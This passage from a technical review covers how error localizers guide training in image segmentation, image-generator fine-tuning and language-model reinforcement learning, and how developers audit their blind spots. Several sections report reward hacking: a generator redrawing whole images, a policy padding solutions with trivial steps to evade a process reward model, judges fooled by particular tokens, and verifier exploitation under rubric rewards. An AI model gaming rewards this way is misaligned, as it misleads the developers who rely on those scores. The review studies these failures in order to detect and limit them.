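The object clusters found many missing parts but also picked up context, such as the track under a train. Subtracting similarity to typical backgrounds restored nearly all of the lost precision. The subtraction didn't work everywhere, and in one example the improved map covered more of the track than the ordinary map did.

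Erasing is an older approach. The developer covers the most active region, say the sheep's head, and retrains the classifier, which must then recognize the sheep from its body. The developer repeats this until the map includes most of the animal. Eventually the whole object may be covered, especially if it is small, while the photo is still labeled as containing a sheep. The classifier then learns to use the surrounding grass as evidence of a sheep.

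Sun and colleagues avoid this by erasing regions without retraining the classifier, so it can't learn new mistakes. They split each photo into four parts that meet near the center of the activation, run the classifier on each part, then cover the active regions and run it again. The body activates more strongly when the head is out of view. The method raised the score of the raw maps from 48.0% to 52.2%.

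Another option is to add a second localizer with different weaknesses. Sun and colleagues used a detector trained to outline whatever stands out in a photo. It finds clean boundaries but is biased toward the center of the image, and in one photo it highlighted a banner and missed a bus. They gave the detector's output more weight where it agreed with the pseudo-label's background. The trained model scored 70.8% on the validation photos with the detector and 66.2% without it.

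### Objects that appear together

Railroad tracks are a harder problem than missing legs because the image labels alone can't resolve it. If nearly every photo of a train also shows tracks, a classifier that looks at the tracks will label the photos correctly. Adding more photos like these doesn't help, but adding photos of tracks without trains would, since "train" would then be the wrong answer.

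Yang and colleagues found the same confusion between birds and branches and between boats and the sea. They suspected that the classifier's last layer had lost the edges and textures that separate an object from its surroundings. They took a second map from an earlier layer, kept only its most confident regions, and trained the main map to match its separation of object from background in those regions. This raised the pseudo-label score for the affected classes from 62.6% to 82.3%. The average over all classes rose less than half as much, from 67.8% to 76.4%.

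Industrial smoke is an extreme case, since it almost always appears with a chimney. Zhang and Hsu (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization*, found that their classifier recognized smoky images accurately, but its map concentrated on the background. They warn that refinement makes such errors worse. Refinement spreads labels to similar neighbors, so it fills in the rest of a wrongly marked chimney just as it fills in the rest of a half-marked sheep.

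Zhang and Hsu's observations also suggest that the errors depend on the choice of network. Maps from a convolutional network separated smoke from chimneys better but had blurry edges, while maps from a vision transformer had sharper edges but more activation in the wrong places. They trained the transformer to match the convolutional network's internal features, so that each could compensate for the other's weakness.

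### When each model labels the next

A developer can also have the trained segmentation model produce new pseudo-labels, then train another model on them. Liu, Desrosiers and colleagues (2021; not the Liu team that developed VPPO) tested this on heart scans in *Segmentation with mixed supervision*. Their localizer was a segmentation model instead of an activation map, trained on three scans with full outlines and 15 with only a few labeled pixels. Its predictions became the labels for a new model, which started from random weights and then labeled the scans for the next model.

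Accuracy improved in the early rounds and then quickly leveled off. Liu and colleagues attribute the plateau to accumulated errors. Training pushes the average error toward zero on the outlined scans, but the other scans have no human outline to correct the model. A consistent error there, such as a boundary drawn too wide, enters the labels, and the next model learns it as correct. The same distinction between random and systematic mistakes applies to masks. The plateau is weak evidence that errors accumulated, however, because accuracy would also level off if the model had already learned all it could from the labels.

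The single-round results show how much a flawed labeler can still help. The results are *Dice scores*. A Dice score is twice the area shared by the prediction and the outline, divided by the sum of their areas. The stronger labeler also learned from the partly labeled scans.

| Outlined scans | Weak labeler | Model trained on its labels | Stronger labeler | Model trained on its labels | Method without pseudo-labels |
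|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54.7 | 63.1 | 71.5 | 74.3 | 86.9 |
| 5 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 79.1 | 81.4 | 88.8 |
| 10 | 78.3 | 81.3 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 90.9 |

Every model did better than the labeler whose labels it was trained on, and the model trained on the weakest labeler's labels gained the most. But all of them did worse than the last method, which directly rewards confident predictions. The difference was nearly 13 points with three outlined scans and less than 2 with ten.

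Liu and colleagues explain the difference by how each method treats doubtful pixels. Let $p$ be the probability that a pixel belongs to the heart and $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ the model's internal score for it. For $p > 0.5$, a pseudo-label of "heart" and a reward for confidence both push $z$ upward, with strengths of

$$1 - p \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(1-p)\,z$$

At $p = 0.55$, the gradient on the pixel's logit has size 0.45 with the pseudo-label and 0.05 with the reward for confidence. The pseudo-label therefore pushes the model strongly toward a class it barely favors, while the reward for confidence hardly changes the prediction until other evidence settles it.

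The reward for confidence can make the model less accurate when it has few outlines to learn from. When Liu and colleagues added the reward to a simpler model with three outlined scans, the Dice score fell from 57.4 to 43.0. With five and ten outlined scans, the score rose by 4.2 and 2.5 points. The much higher scores in the last column of the table also required a second branch of the network, trained on the outlines, that guided the predictions.

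Yang and colleagues had more success with a loop in which a segmentation model's predictions train the activation maps and the maps train the segmentation model. This raised the score of the pseudo-labels on the training photos from 72.3% to 78.5%, about halfway to the 84.0% that maps reached when human outlines guided them. In every round, the loop removes any predicted object that isn't in the image's label. This outside check may be why errors did less harm, although it can't catch tracks labeled as a train.

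### Segmentation scores in 2025 and 2026

By 2024, the remaining gap was small on some measures. A standard network trained on Yang and colleagues' pseudo-labels scored 76.5% on the PASCAL VOC validation photos, about one point below the same network trained on human outlines. On the separate test photos, the gap was 4.4 points (75.3% with pseudo-labels and 79.7% with human outlines). Design choices tuned on the validation photos may partly explain why the gap was larger on the test photos.

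Newer methods use large pretrained models. *DiCLIP* (2026), which uses a model trained on pairs of images and captions called CLIP, scores 78.8% on VOC and 48.7% on COCO, a harder set with 80 kinds of object. *CRF Loss is How Networks Should Learn Boundaries in Weakly Supervised Segmentation* (2026) reports 81.1% on VOC and 56.5% on COCO, with predictions averaged over altered copies of each photo. These systems use different networks, so only part of the improvement over earlier years comes from better localization. Image labels also now work nearly as well as more expensive ones. A comparison in *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (2026) lists 74.5% for a method that uses image labels and a language model, and 75.7% for one that uses hand-drawn boxes around the objects.

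Many recent pipelines use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects without naming them. *Emerging Trends in Pseudo-Label Refinement for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes the usual combination, in which each SAM outline takes the class of the pseudo-label that overlaps it most. The activation map then only has to locate the object, so incomplete coverage matters much less. But if the map highlights the tracks instead of the train, SAM will outline the tracks and the pipeline will label them as a train. The same review reports that these methods still perform substantially worse than training on full outlines.

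Researchers disagree about whether a method that uses SAM still counts as weakly supervised. Cai and Abhayaratne object that SAM learned from more than a billion outlines, so it isn't a fair addition to a method that supposedly relies on image labels alone. Newer work still uses SAM models. *TAG* (2026) adapts a later version, SAM3, using image labels, and trains on 1,464 VOC photos, while most methods use 10,582.

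### Heatmaps of flaws in generated images

In text-to-image generation, the localizer again marks defects, such as a hand with six fingers or a sign with garbled letters. In 2024, Liang and colleagues used detailed human feedback to train a model that predicts a quality score for a generated image and a heatmap of the regions that look wrong or don't match the prompt.

*ImageDoctor* (2025), a later model of this type, receives a higher reward when its predicted heatmap resembles the one that people marked. It also draws boxes around flaws, and the reward requires the boxes to cover the whole marked area (recall) while including as little normal image as possible (precision). Without the precision requirement, the model could get a high reward by boxing the entire image, much as the models of Arunkumar and colleagues padded their explanations when the reward left out precision.

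*Focus-N-Fix* (Xing, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used heatmaps to limit what fine-tuning may change. It extends DRaFT, which adjusts an image generator's weights by following the gradient of a reward model's score. For each prompt $c$, training works as follows.

1. The original generator turns random noise into a reference image $I_0$.
2. The localizer produces a heatmap of $I_0$. A threshold converts it into a mask $M$, with 1 for flagged pixels and 0 for the rest, and the procedure enlarges the flagged regions slightly.
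3. The generator in training turns the same noise into a new image $I$.
4. The update raises the reward of $I$ but penalizes changes outside the mask:

$$r(I, c) - \beta\, \big\| (1 - M) \odot (I_0 - I) \big\|$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta = 0$ or every pixel is flagged, the method is ordinary DRaFT. The finished generator runs without a heatmap.

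In the pipelines for text, the mask scales the correction. Here the reward covers the whole image, and the mask determines where the generator can change the image without penalty. The penalty is similar to a KL penalty that applies only to unflagged regions.

### Fewer side effects, about as many repairs

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open model. They trained one version to reduce visual defects, using heatmaps from Liang and colleagues' model, and another to reduce unwanted sexual content, using gradient maps from a simple classifier. For each aim, they chose 100 prompts on which the original model did badly, and 11 people compared the old and new images for each prompt. They also tested *reward guidance*, which steers each image during generation without changing the model's weights. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a clear change.

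| Method | Defects: better | Defects: worse | Prompt match: worse | Sexual content: better | Sexual content: worse | Other quality: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 54 | 23 | 23 | 59 | 11 | 52 |
| Focus-N-Fix | 56 | 7 | 7 | 69 | 1 | 26 |
| Reward guidance | 28 | 21 | 22 | 48 | 3 | 42 |
| Reward guidance with a mask | 24 | 21 | 15 | 51 | 6 | 27 |

The first three columns describe the version trained to reduce defects, and the last three describe the version trained to reduce sexual content. For visual defects, the mask mainly prevented new damage and hardly changed how many images improved. In reward guidance, the mask also reduced harm to other qualities but had no consistent effect on the intended improvement.

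A likely reason is that DRaFT often raises its reward by drawing a different picture. Asked for a coffee mug, it removed the garbled text from the mug. Focus-N-Fix keeps most of the original picture, so it has less room to raise its reward this way. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, Focus-N-Fix's images scored 0.78 against the originals in the defect experiment, and DRaFT's scored 0.55. Some of that similarity is by design, because the researchers chose $\beta$ partly to keep the score above 0.75 in the sexual-content experiment and then repeated the procedure for defects.

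After training models against sexual content, Xing and colleagues also generated images for 1,632 general prompts unrelated to that aim. In several categories, including object positions and properties, Focus-N-Fix lost significantly less of the original model's ability to follow the prompt than DRaFT did.

These experiments don't establish how accurate the mask has to be. Xing and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty but didn't compare their masks with random or deliberately shifted ones. That comparison matters because random cut-offs gave most of the benefit on one task in the robot experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Simple gradient maps can do poorly in reliability tests, so their success here is encouraging, but it could also mean that a rough mask is enough.

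### Defects outside the mask

A narrow mask protects more of the image, including any defects the heatmap model missed. Suppose the heatmap model reliably flags bad hands but rarely flags garbled signs. The generator may redraw the hands, but the penalty discourages it from changing the signs. The reference image always comes from the original generator, so training keeps pulling unflagged signs back toward their garbled form. As in the earlier example with two kinds of error, the missed kind would make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

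The penalty is soft, so the image model can still repair a defect that the heatmap misses if the repair raises the reward enough. That requires the reward model to detect the defect. When one model produces both the score and the heatmap, as in the defect experiment, both may miss the same flaws.

False alarms do less harm than missed defects. If the localizer flags a region that has no defect, the generator may change that region freely, just as DRaFT lets it change the whole image. Enlarging the mask therefore protects less of the image but is more likely to cover the whole defect.

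Xing and colleagues show four failures, two for each aim, but don't say whether the heatmap or something else caused them. Of the 100 prompts chosen for obvious defects, 44 showed no clear improvement, and a missed region is one of several possible reasons. They do point out that heatmaps handle flaws with no specific location badly. If the prompt asks for a dog and the image has none, no existing region is wrong, so it is unclear what the localizer should mark. Style and overall beauty have no location either. For such flaws, they suggest training on the whole image first and using the mask afterward for local repairs.

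Instead of a separate heatmap model, *STAR* (2026) uses the generator's own matching of words to image regions to spread a single whole-image reward over regions and generation steps. It improved existing reinforcement learning methods with almost no added training overhead, especially on prompts that require fine control of local content. But a generator that ignores a word in the prompt may also give a poor signal about where that word belongs, so STAR's localization could share the generator's blind spots.

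*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward for the absence of visual defects, without locating them. The usual rewards tend to miss these defects. With every combination of rewards tested, images became more realistic and matched their prompts better. Beauty scores sometimes fell slightly because the generator stopped producing the oversaturated colors that raise those scores.

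## Design choices that limit the damage

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM helped the policies trained with VPPO but ruined a policy whose only reward was the PRM's score. Developers can therefore limit the damage from a localizer's errors, even without making it more accurate, by restricting what it controls and checking it where it is most likely to be wrong.

### Let the outcome set the direction

A localizer does the least harm if it only divides credit among tokens. The outcome reward then determines whether those tokens become more or less likely, and by how much in total.

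Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Teacher?*, give a rule for dividing the credit within a step. Their localizer is a self-distillation teacher, which has extra information such as the correct answer in view. Let $\delta_t$ be the log-probability that the teacher gives to token $t$ minus the log-probability that the policy gives it, and let $\sigma$ be +1 for a step that training should encourage and −1 for one that it should discourage. Each token gets the share $q_t$ of the step's credit:

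$$w_t = \text{clip}\big(e^{\sigma\delta_t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\big), \qquad q_t = \frac{w_t}{\sum_s w_s}$$

The clip function keeps each weight between the two limits. For example, the faulty subtraction in the notebook solution ends with the tokens "12", "=" and "9". The solution failed, so $\sigma = -1$. Suppose the three tokens have a total credit of −3, $\epsilon$ is 0.2, and the teacher agrees with the policy on the first two tokens. If the teacher detects the error, $\delta$ is −2 for "9". If it wrongly supports the digit, $\delta$ is +2.

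| How the pipeline uses the score | Error detected: "12" and "=", each | Error detected: "9" | Wrong digit supported: "12" and "=", each | Wrong digit supported: "9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score is the credit | 0 | −2.00 | 0 | +2.00 |
| Score divides −3, no clipping | −0.32 | −2.36 | −1.40 | −0.19 |
| Score divides −3, with clipping | −0.94 | −1.13 | −1.07 | −0.86 |

If the score only divides the credit, rather than serving as the credit itself, the wrong digit gets a penalty instead of a reward even when the teacher makes a mistake. Clipping here keeps each token's share between two-thirds and one and a half times an equal share. It also reduces the benefit of a good localizer, which in this example raises the penalty on the wrong digit only from 1 to 1.13.

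Li and colleagues compared several ways of using a teacher's score. The table shows average accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B on mathematics and for an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on visual reasoning.

| Method | What sets the direction | Mathematics | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | Outcome | 84.7 | 55.5 |
| OPSD | Teacher | 80.1 | 54.1 |
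| RLSD | Outcome | 83.9 | 58.2 |
| DCSD | Outcome, with some exceptions | 88.6 | 61.1 |

OPSD follows the teacher's score directly, and it lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 65.8% to 50.0%. RLSD multiplies the outcome's advantage by a positive weight based on the teacher's score, so the outcome still determines the direction of the update. This avoided most of the damage, and RLSD scored 63.3% on the same test. The localizer still didn't guarantee a gain, since RLSD did slightly worse than GRPO on mathematics.

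Like any mask of non-negative weights, this design can't penalize a wrong step in a solution that reaches the right answer. DCSD, the method Li and colleagues propose, makes exceptions. After each step, it measures how likely the policy would be to give the correct answer if it had to answer immediately. If the step changed the correct answer's lead over its competitors by enough, the step is rewarded if the lead grew and penalized if it shrank, whatever the final answer. This happened for about 6% of tokens. The test needs an answer key and extra computation after every step.

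DCSD also gives more credit to steps that add more new information to the policy's internal representations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the exceptions helped. Its lead on mathematics depends mostly on MATH-500, which supplies 500 of the 660 problems. DCSD scored 96.0% on that benchmark in this comparison but 93.6% in another, so part of the lead may be chance.

When a localizer has to supply rewards of its own, potential-based shaping keeps its errors from changing which policy is best.

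### Use the localizer only when every attempt fails

A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group 66% of the time, and GRPO then gives it no training signal. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a PRM only for groups in which every attempt fails, and ordinary GRPO for the rest.

When every attempt fails, each step gets the sum of its own PRM score and those of all later steps in the same solution. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns these sums into advantages. The table gives average percent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen2.5 policies.

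| Training signal | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant without a localizer | 26.6 | – |
| One PRM score per solution, for all groups | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| One PRM score per solution, only when every attempt fails | 26.7 | – |
| PRM scores for each step, for all groups | 21.7 | – |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

For the smaller policy, using the process reward model (PRM) only on failed groups raised accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%, even with a single score per solution. Scoring each step instead added only about one more percentage point.

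Agrawal and colleagues report average relative improvements over GRPO of about 20% and 12% for VeriGate, or 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. About two-thirds of the smaller policy's gain comes from one benchmark of 83 competition problems. VeriGate leads Dr. GRPO, which needs no PRM, by only 1.2 points.

Another experiment helps explain why the restriction works. Agrawal and colleagues trained the smaller policy only on problems where every attempt had failed after an initial round of GRPO. The policy then averaged 14.9% with GRPO, 23.4% with the PRM's score as the only reward, and 24.7% with VeriGate. The PRM was therefore useful where the answer key gave no signal, and much of its harm in the main experiment probably came from replacing the answer key on problems where it worked.

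These failed groups are common. Before training, the smaller policy failed every attempt on 46% of the problems in MATH, a standard training set, and on 83% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. On the harder set, the PRM would determine the direction of training for most problems. Its scores were also less closely related to correctness there, so its blind spots on difficult problems remain a risk.

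Summing the scores can also favor longer solutions. Suppose one failed solution has two steps, another has four, and every step scores 0.5. The sums from each step to the end are 1.0 and 0.5 for the shorter solution, and 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 for the longer one. The first two steps of the longer solution get positive advantages and all the others get negative ones, even though the PRM scored every step the same. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the sums for a problem doesn't change the advantages, but their proof doesn't cover adding one to every step's score, so a policy could still benefit from padding a failed solution with easy steps.

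The main drawback of this design is that it doesn't locate errors in groups with both right and wrong answers. VPPO does, because it uses its PRM on every failed solution, but it therefore depends more on the PRM's accuracy.

### Give unflagged text some weight

Suppose a mask gives every flagged part of a failed output a weight of 1. The developer can give the unflagged parts a small weight, or *floor*, instead of zero. With a floor of $w_0$, an error that the localizer flags with probability $r$ has an average weight of

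$$r + (1-r)\,w_0$$

The table shows the effect of a floor of 0.2. The last row assumes that the localizer flags 5% of sound text by mistake.

| Part of the output | Average weight, no floor | Average weight, floor of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error with recall 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Error with recall 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Error with recall 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Sound text | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The floor increases correction of the error with a recall of 0.3 by almost half, and it also provides some correction for errors the localizer never flags. In the earlier example with two kinds of error, it would leave about 115 type B errors after five rounds instead of 178, and about 143 errors in total instead of 208. That total is close to the 135 left by a localizer with the same overall recall but no blind spot.

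That calculation leaves out the penalty on sound text. In a failed solution with nine sound steps and one wrong step of the harder kind, the floor adds 0.14 to the wrong step's weight and a total of 1.71, about 12 times as much, to the sound steps. As with GRPO, the added penalty on them is smaller when successful solutions in the same group share those steps. A floor also requires a separate outcome reward, because if the flags are the only reward, an unflagged output receives no penalty and the floor has no effect.

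A more sensitive threshold catches more errors, but only those whose scores narrowly missed the old threshold. It would hardly help with the step that treated 481 as prime, which one PRM scored 88.9 out of 100. It also does more harm if the policy acts on nearly every false alarm, as it did in RLFR.

No study discussed here isolates the effect of a floor, but an experiment with a hard mask shows why masks can help and how they fail. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a PRM without answer keys by having a language model check each step 16 times and taking the majority verdict. It then used the PRM's verdict on the whole solution as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The mask kept positive credit only on steps the PRM approved, kept penalties only on steps it flagged, and set the rest to zero.

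Average accuracy on MATH-500 and two years of AIME was 44.0% with the mask and 41.1% without it. Two or three AIME problems would account for this difference. Without a limit on steps, the policy learned to split simple operations into many steps. The PRM flagged few errors in these long solutions, so the mask removed most penalties. A floor would have kept part of each penalty regardless of what the PRM flagged.

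More direct evidence for soft weights comes from majority voting in self-rewarding training. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier whose accepted answers were right only 25–39% of the time. Giving extra weight to the votes for accepted answers still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding the rejected answers made training worse. These weights applied to whole answers, so the result may not carry over to steps or tokens.

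### Retrain the localizer as the policy changes

A localizer's overall recall falls as training removes the easy errors, and the policy's new errors may also be harder to recognize. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Variation in Verification* by having 15 language models judge one another's solutions without access to the answers. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it never rejected a right solution, its $J$ for the stronger model would be only 0.17.

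Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other errors that were easy to spot. Stronger models tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter verifier shrank as the models producing the solutions got stronger.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training, so the fall from 68% to 17% doesn't measure drift. A policy usually improves during training by much less than the gap between those two models. But Gupta and Joshi cite separate evidence that a PRM trained once, before reinforcement learning, becomes less accurate as training proceeds.

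False alarms may also increase. In the hardest quarter of Zhou and colleagues' problems, verifiers rejected 49% of correct solutions, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they sometimes rejected a correct solution because their own was wrong. As a policy masters the easy problems, more of what it can still learn comes from hard ones, where verifiers do badly.

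To keep the localizer up to date, a developer can periodically sample the current policy's outputs, label the errors and retrain on those labels. The labels have to cover unflagged text too. At the end of the five-round example, a sample of only flagged text would contain none of the 128 errors that the localizer misses. Retraining on the localizer's own verdicts wouldn't reveal those errors either.

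Retraining can work well for known errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted wrong answers containing certain tokens. After researchers fine-tuned the judge on these tokens, the average number of such mistakes per training run fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses they had seen across two datasets disappeared. But a new search found tokens that made the retrained judges accept wrong answers 9–31% of the time.

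If the localizer is a probe, the developer can retrain it on the current policy's text and still keep RLFR's safeguard of reading activations from a frozen copy.

### Spend expensive checks where they matter most

People and strong models can't check every output, so the choice of what to check matters. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for a value function, which predicts how likely an agent is to succeed from its current state. The agents do long tasks, such as searching a collection of documents or applying legal rules. To check a prediction, the researchers return the agent to an earlier state, let it finish the task again and record whether it succeeds.

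Each of these continuations is expensive, so FOCUS estimates which state would benefit most from another one. Suppose the value function predicts a success probability of $v$, and $N$ continuations from that state have had an average success rate of $\bar G$. With $\kappa$ as the weight of the prediction, the combined estimate is

$$\mu = \frac{\kappa v + N\bar G}{\kappa + N}$$

The expected squared error of the original prediction is then

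$$\hat e^2 = (v-\mu)^2 + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+N+1}$$

and FOCUS runs the next continuation from the state with the highest priority

$$g = \frac{2\kappa^2 \hat e^2 + (N-\kappa)\,\mu(1-\mu)}{(\kappa+N)^3}$$

For example, suppose the value function predicts a 90% chance of success at two states, each state has had one continuation, and $\kappa$ is 1, as in the experiments. If the continuation failed at one state and succeeded at the other, the state with the failure gets a much higher priority (about 0.071 versus 0.005) because the result contradicted the prediction. The continuations improve the credit for the current update and also train the value function.

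With the same amount of text generated per training step, a 9-billion-parameter agent reached 55.4% accuracy on the search benchmark with FOCUS and 48.2% with GRPO. On legal reasoning, it reached 56.5% and 52.4%. The legal reasoning gain appears to come mostly from choosing which states to check, rather than from the extra checks themselves, because FOCUS with randomly chosen states reached only 52.7%. TRACE, a rule that favors states where both success and failure are likely, reached 55.9%, so the exact formula may matter less than avoiding random choice. With a 27-billion-parameter agent, FOCUS's lead over GRPO fell to 2.0 points, and the 90% interval included zero.

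FOCUS corrects a value function, not an error-finder. A low predicted chance of success can mean that the agent made a mistake or that the task is hard, and extra continuations don't show which part of the text is wrong. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether their rule finds blind spots.

Comparing a localizer's flags with the outcome reward suggests where to check it. Failed outputs with no flags are good candidates, because the localizer must have missed something if the outcome reward is right. Correct answers with several flags may reveal false alarms, or wrong steps that happened to cancel out. Checking only passages where the localizer has low confidence would miss errors it leaves unflagged with high confidence. Reviewers should also check some random unflagged passages in successful outputs, because the outcome doesn't signal errors there.

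Gupta and Joshi describe two results that support targeting, though both concern whole answers. In one, a small language model rechecked only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, since such checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by only 6%. In the other, researchers obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems in a self-rewarding run. This prevented collapse when they targeted particular problems but not when they chose problems at random.

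### Which choice addresses which error

A developer can combine these choices. For example, a pipeline could divide credit in groups with mixed results, use a PRM's scores only when every attempt fails, and retrain the PRM between batches.

| Choice | Localizer errors it limits | Errors it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the outcome set direction and total credit | Misses and false alarms that would reverse the direction of credit | Wrong steps in successful outputs | Less benefit from a good localizer |
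| Use the localizer only when every attempt fails | Errors on problems where the answer key gives a useful signal | Blind spots on the hardest problems | No help locating errors in groups with mixed results |
| Give unflagged text some weight | Misses, including kinds of error with zero recall | False alarms, and wrong steps in successful outputs | More correction of sound text |
| Retrain on the current policy's outputs | Falling recall, and misses that the policy has learned to trigger | Kinds of error missing from the new labels | Repeated labeling |
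| Target expensive checks | Misses and false alarms that conflict with the outcome | Errors that don't affect the outcome | Extra continuations, people's time or a stronger model |

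## Checking the trained model for what the localizer missed

None of these choices removes every blind spot, so a developer also has to check the finished model. In the five-round example, the localizer's flag count overstated the improvement, and even checking every flag wouldn't reveal the errors it didn't flag.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that when a filter decides which items people review, people can't tell from the labels on flagged items whether the filter missed any errors. Even if they checked every flagged item, they would record the same labels whether all the unflagged items were sound or all were wrong, so someone has to check unflagged items too.

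### Random checks of unflagged parts

Suppose people confirm 600 of the localizer's flags as real errors, and 20,000 parts of the outputs have no flag. A careful check of 500 unflagged parts, chosen at random, finds 10 errors, or 2%. That implies about 400 misses in all, so

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{600}{600 + 400} = 60\%$$

With only 10 errors found, the true rate among unflagged parts could plausibly be from 1.1% to 3.6%. The 95% range for recall is therefore roughly 45% to 73%.

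Finding no errors doesn't prove perfect recall. If the 500 parts had all been sound, the error rate among unflagged parts could still be as high as 0.6%, which allows for about 120 misses. Smaller checks can greatly overstate recall. In an example from Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a search returns 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, and the other 3,000 are among 100,000 that it didn't return. A check of 100 of those 100,000 will find nothing relevant about 5% of the time, and recall will then be estimated at 100% instead of 25%. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own system a reason to keep the check small.

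Tolerating fewer misses requires more checks. To rule out 100 or more misses among 20,000 unflagged parts with 95% confidence, a developer has to check about 600 parts and find no errors. Ruling out 20 or more takes about 2,800 checks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, without further assumptions, no method of choosing which parts to check can do fundamentally better.

These figures assume the parts are independent. Errors tend to cluster within an output, so checking one part from each of 500 outputs is more informative than checking 50 parts from each of 10 outputs.

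The developer can check a larger share of some groups, such as parts the localizer almost flagged. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the estimate stays valid if the developer samples randomly within each group and weights each group by its size, even if the confidence scores that define the groups are inaccurate. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) recommends checking every group at some minimum rate.

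The developer can use the sample for a guarantee only once. If they retrain the localizer on the misses, or change its threshold because of them, they need a fresh sample to test the new version.

### What two inspectors both overlook

Human checkers miss errors too. If they notice only 80% of the errors, the 10 they found represent about 12.5 actual errors, and the estimated recall drops from 60% to 55%. Having a second checker review the same outputs independently makes it possible to estimate how many errors both missed.

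Suppose the first inspector finds 120 errors and the second finds 80, with 48 on both lists. The first inspector found 48 of the second's 80, or 60%. If the first inspector also found 60% of all errors, the total is

$$N \approx \frac{120 \times 80}{48} = 200$$

The two lists contain 152 different errors, so about 48 more are on neither. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of capture.

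The estimate assumes that one inspector finding an error doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. Shared blind spots break this assumption and make the estimate too low. If the outputs contain another 100 errors of a kind that neither inspector recognizes, the lists don't change, and the estimate stays at 200 when the true total is 300. Inspectors who specialize in different kinds of error make the estimate too high.

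Two lists alone aren't enough to detect such dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease records, recommends at least three sources for this reason. For software inspections, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives a minimum of four inspectors. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (Chatterjee and Bhuyan, 2017) instead models the dependence directly, using data split into groups.

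The localizer can serve as one inspector if the person doesn't see its flags first. A person who sees the flags will tend to find the same errors, which makes the total look too small and the localizer's recall look too high.

### Comparing each kind of error before and after training

To find a learned gap, the developer repeats these checks on the model before and after training, using the same prompts. The checkers sort errors by kind and shouldn't know which model wrote each output. Gupta and Joshi likewise recommend reporting a checker's error rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training.

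The results should include the number of errors of each kind per output as well as each kind's share of the total. A kind's share can grow while its number falls, as happened with type B errors in the five-round example. The results should also include the localizer's recall on each kind. If overall recall falls but recall on each kind stays the same, the mix of errors has changed. If recall on one kind falls, the policy may have shifted toward versions of that error that the localizer misses.

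In a small sample, a chance difference can be mistaken for a learned gap. If 500 unflagged parts contain 10 errors before training and another 500 contain 20 afterward, a difference that large would arise about 6% of the time even if the true error rate had not changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 2% to 4%, the developer needs about 1,100 unflagged parts from each model.

### Judges that played no part in training

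Language models can check far more text than people can. But the model that supplied the reward is a poor judge of the trained model, because training favored outputs it accepts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between a training verifier's verdicts and those of outside judges.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The runs in each subject differed only in the verifier, which was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on training, provided the reference judgments. Compared with the panel's majority,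 the weak verifier wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria before training, while the strong one wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues computed an *exploitation rate*, the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but didn't at the last checkpoint, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three judges reject it ($J$ isn't Youden's index). They also scored the medical models on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

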